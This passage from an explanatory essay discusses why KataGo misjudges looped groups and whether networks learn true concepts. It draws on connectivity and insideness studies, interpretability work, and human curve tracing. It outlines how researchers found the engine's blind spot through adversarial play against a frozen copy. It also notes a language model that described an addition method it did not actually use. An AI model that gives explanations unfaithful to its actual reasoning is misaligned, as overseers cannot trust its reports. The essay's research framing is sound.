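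Wu's view is hard to refute because almost any pattern of errors could come from some mixture of heuristics. A probe for liberties or eyes, trained on ordinary chains, could make the view more precise. If the engine has learned a fuzzy concept, the probe should keep working on unfamiliar open chains but fail on closed ones. If the probe failed on every unfamiliar shape, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

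### Whether learners converge on the same concepts

The LessWrong discussion in which Wu set out his hypothesis also covered the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that some concepts fit the world so well that very different learners will all arrive at them. One commenter described a natural concept such as "tree" as an attractor in the space of all possible concepts. A learner that starts near a slightly different concept should end up at the natural one. The hypothesis matters for AI safety because a system that divides up the world as people do would be easier to understand and direct.

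The commenter counted KataGo as evidence against the hypothesis. Go has very simple rules, and few concepts are as clear as a liberty, but KataGo seems to have learned a concept that is very close to liberties and not quite the same. The difference hardly matters in ordinary play, but an opponent who looks for it can build a winning strategy on it.

Others in the discussion saw the same facts as a near miss. One wrote that the network had almost learned the natural concept and only lacked robustness, and predicted that methods for making networks more robust would bring it closer. This commenter later became uncertain. Another saw the attack as a further stage of the same learning process, now applied to the errors in KataGo's concepts.

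Wu's reply explains how a network could learn a concept close to the right one and keep it. The correct liberty count and the running total are both simple, and natural play provides so little data to tell them apart that a small difference in how easy they are to learn can decide which one the network learns. In the hypothesis's terms, there are two attractors instead of one, and almost nothing in natural play would move a network from the running total to the correct count.

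Later results partly support the near-miss reading. Robustness training did improve KataGo's judgment, as the commenter predicted. But if the network had been close to the true concept, a modest amount of further training should have been enough for it to learn that concept. After nine rounds of attack and defence, it was still vulnerable to another variant of the attack.

Neither side mentioned that the separately trained Go programs, including the vision transformer, seem to have converged with each other on the same mistake, but not with people. This supports the hypothesis's claim that similar training leads to similar concepts, but weakens the claim that matters most for safety, that people will share those concepts. The evidence is modest because the hypothesis is about very different learners. These programs learned from similar data with similar methods, so the human player is the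 only very different learner in the comparison.

### Networks and closed curves

Researchers had found it hard to get networks to judge connections long before KataGo. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a simple machine that makes many local measurements of an image, adds them up with weights and answers yes if the total is above a threshold. They proved that if each measurement covers only a small region, the machine can't tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof works for Go stones:

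```
one chain       one chain       two chains      two chains
X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X
X . . . . . .   . . . . . . X   X . . . . . X   . . . . . . .
X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X
. . . . . . X   X . . . . . .   . . . . . . .   X . . . . . X
X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X   X X X X X X X
```

On each board, a stone at the left end and a stone at the right end each join the middle row to either the top row or the bottom row. If one stone joins it to the top row and the other to the bottom row, all the stones form one chain. If both join it to the same row, the stones form a closed ring and a separate line.

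Suppose no measurement covers both ends. The total for a board is then $M+L+R$, where $M$ comes from the parts that all four boards share, $L$ from the left end and $R$ from the right. Write $L_1$ and $R_1$ for a join to the top row, and $L_2$ and $R_2$ for a join to the bottom row. Then

$$(M+L_1+R_2)+(M+L_2+R_1)=(M+L_1+R_1)+(M+L_2+R_2)$$

The two totals on the left belong to the single chains, so both must be above the threshold, while the two on the right must be at or below it. But the left pair and the right pair have the same sum, so no choice of weights can meet these conditions.

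KataGo isn't subject to this limit because it has many layers, and later layers can combine what earlier ones computed at the two ends. Minsky and Papert also showed that although a single weighted sum can't check connectedness, a step-by-step procedure that keeps track of where it has been can do so with very little memory.

Deep networks can often answer such questions in practice, but not necessarily by following the curve. In *Five Points to Check When Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained a network to detect whether an image contained a closed outline, and it did very well. A network limited to evidence from small patches also did well. The images apparently contained enough local clues that neither network needed to check whether the line closed, so a high score was poor evidence that either had learned the concept of a closed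 curve.

*Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (Villalobos, Štih and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the Go problem. The task was to mark every point of an image that lies inside a closed curve. Simple methods can do this exactly. One draws a straight line from the point to the edge of the image and checks whether it crosses the curve an odd number of times. Another spreads a label inward from the edge until it meets the curve. The researchers showed that fairly small networks could implement such methods for any curve, but most of the networks they trained on examples learned solutions that didn't work on new kinds of curve.

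The exception was a *recurrent* network, which applies the same weights at every step, trained on small images. It learned a solution that worked on almost any curve. Each of KataGo's layers has its own weights, so KataGo has to learn every step of a long procedure separately, which may be part of why it didn't learn a general one. But a recurrent Go network wouldn't necessarily do better on loops. It could spread a label round a loop repeatedly without changing the result, but if it added up liberties, it could keep adding the same ones for as long as it ran.

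### Heuristics and algorithms in other networks

*When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?* (2025) examines when a network learns a general algorithm and when it learns a heuristic instead. Ye, Fu and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether two points in a graph are connected, which is the same problem as deciding whether two stones belong to the same chain. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve the problem if and only if the shortest route between any two connected points has at most $3^L$ links. Two layers can handle routes of up to 9 links, and three layers up to 27.

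The transformer learned the exact algorithm if most of its training examples were within this limit. If too many were beyond it, the transformer learned to guess from how many links each point had, which is often right because points with many links are usually connected to most of the others. Standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the examples that were too large were removed.

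This is a direct counterexample to the idea that networks can only collect heuristics. It also suggests an experiment in which developers, instead of simply adding more loops to KataGo's training, start with loops small enough for the network to follow completely and enlarge them gradually. Small images helped in the insideness study too. The comparison with Go has limits, though, because connection is a yes-or-no question, so reaching the same point twice doesn't change the answer. KataGo also already trains on small boards, where large loops don't fit.

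A mixture of heuristics can also be reliable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how one of Anthropic's language models added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1.

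The model could state the rule without having used it, so asking a system to explain its rule is a weak test of whether it has learned the concept. The example also shows that two rough methods can give an exact answer if each corrects the other's errors, so calling a system "only heuristics" isn't in itself a criticism. In KataGo, though, nothing seems to correct the main method's errors when a large loop closes.

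### People can stop and count

People also play Go largely by pattern. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says he plays mainly by "snap pattern recognition", with some reading on top. He finds programming quite different, and writes code almost as if it were a proof, tracking every condition that has to hold. If an expert's everyday judgment of groups also rests on patterns, the use of patterns can't be what separates KataGo from people.

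People also misjudge loops at first. Wu mentions that the two-headed dragon tricks players who haven't seen one, because both of its eyes look false. But after someone explains the idea, perhaps with a few examples, players can usually apply it. Wu contrasts this with networks, which seem to need examples across a great many variations before they become mostly right.

That comparison favours people in one respect. A human beginner learns what a liberty is from a definition, whereas KataGo's network has to learn which features matter from board positions, some flags and the results of games. A person who had watched millions of games without hearing the rules might also form a concept that failed on loops. The experiments therefore compare different ways of teaching as well as different kinds of learner.

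People seem to use a procedure even for simple visual judgments about connection. Jolicoeur, Ullman and Mackay (1986), in *Curve Tracing*, showed people two marks and asked whether both were on the same curve. People took longer when the marks were further apart along the curve, even though the straight-line distance stayed the same. They were apparently tracing the curve mentally. A Go player can do this with a chain of any length by taking more time, but KataGo's network applies the same number of layers to every position.

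In the essay *The weakness of AI Go programs*, Bram Cohen argues that the programs lack a way to connect intuition and logic. KataGo's search follows the rules exactly and its network has excellent intuition, but the two hardly interact. A person can work out a local fight, conclude that a group has six liberties, and then see the whole board differently. KataGo's search gives the network no such summary, and only plays out moves and runs the network again for another estimate.

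Cohen adds that a person benefits from knowing which details don't matter. If an attacker must fill eight liberties and the order is free, there are 8! = 40,320 possible sequences, but a person only has to count to eight. A search that recognizes repeated positions can reduce this to 256 combinations of filled and empty liberties, but it must also consider the defender's replies and moves elsewhere on the board. This helps explain why KataGo could examine a billion positions and still choose a losing move.

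In one sense KataGo already has the exact procedure, because its rules code counts every chain's liberties correctly but passes only the lowest counts to the network. So for literal liberties, the network lacks access to an answer that KataGo already computes, and passing on the full count would take little extra computation.

Giving an engine liberty counts probably wouldn't be enough to fix its misjudgment of cyclic groups, since they did little to help Rémi Coulom's network with long chains. A count doesn't show whether a half-finished eye will become a real one. There is no quick exact procedure for determining whether a group is alive, so a program has to estimate at least part of the answer.

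People also need a cue to stop and count, such as a very large group with no obvious eyes, because they can't count for every group on every move. KataGo's estimate is often above 99% when its loop is already in serious danger, so a program that ran an exact procedure only when its network's estimate was uncertain would skip it in these positions. Running the procedure for every large group without two certain eyes would avoid the problem, but a programmer would have to write that rule, or the network would have to learn when its estimates are unreliable.

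### What one game can support

The safest inference from KataGo is that very strong average play doesn't guarantee sound judgment in rare cases. One counterexample is enough to show this, and there are now thousands. It is also safe to conclude that the 2022 network sometimes treated closed and open chains differently when the difference didn't matter. Anyone crediting a system with a concept should therefore test it on cases where the concept and its likely substitutes would lead to different answers.

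Networks can learn general rules with the right training, as the recurrent networks did for insideness and the transformers did for connectivity. But those were small, isolated problems, while KataGo has to judge connection, eyes, races and territory at once, with a limited number of layers. It is still an open question whether a network can learn an exact rule as a small part of such a large task. The Go experiments are evidence against this only for the training methods tried so far.

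Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be a favourable case for robustness because the programs are far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is adversarial by nature. They conclude that if researchers can't make a Go program robust, they will probably find it even harder in open-ended applications. This is a reasonable warning about average performance but a weaker forecast about other systems. A Go network can't write down an intermediate result, ask a question or run a program to count something. A system that can do these things has more ways than KataGo to catch an error, though it also gives an attacker many more things to try.

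Claims that a person would never make such a mistake also need care. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human robust* if nobody can get it to make game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make. KataGo doesn't meet that standard. But researchers found its blunder by playing about a million games against a frozen copy and querying its outputs at will, which nobody can do with a human professional. People clearly handle these loops better than KataGo does, but we don't know how many blind spots a similar search would find in them.
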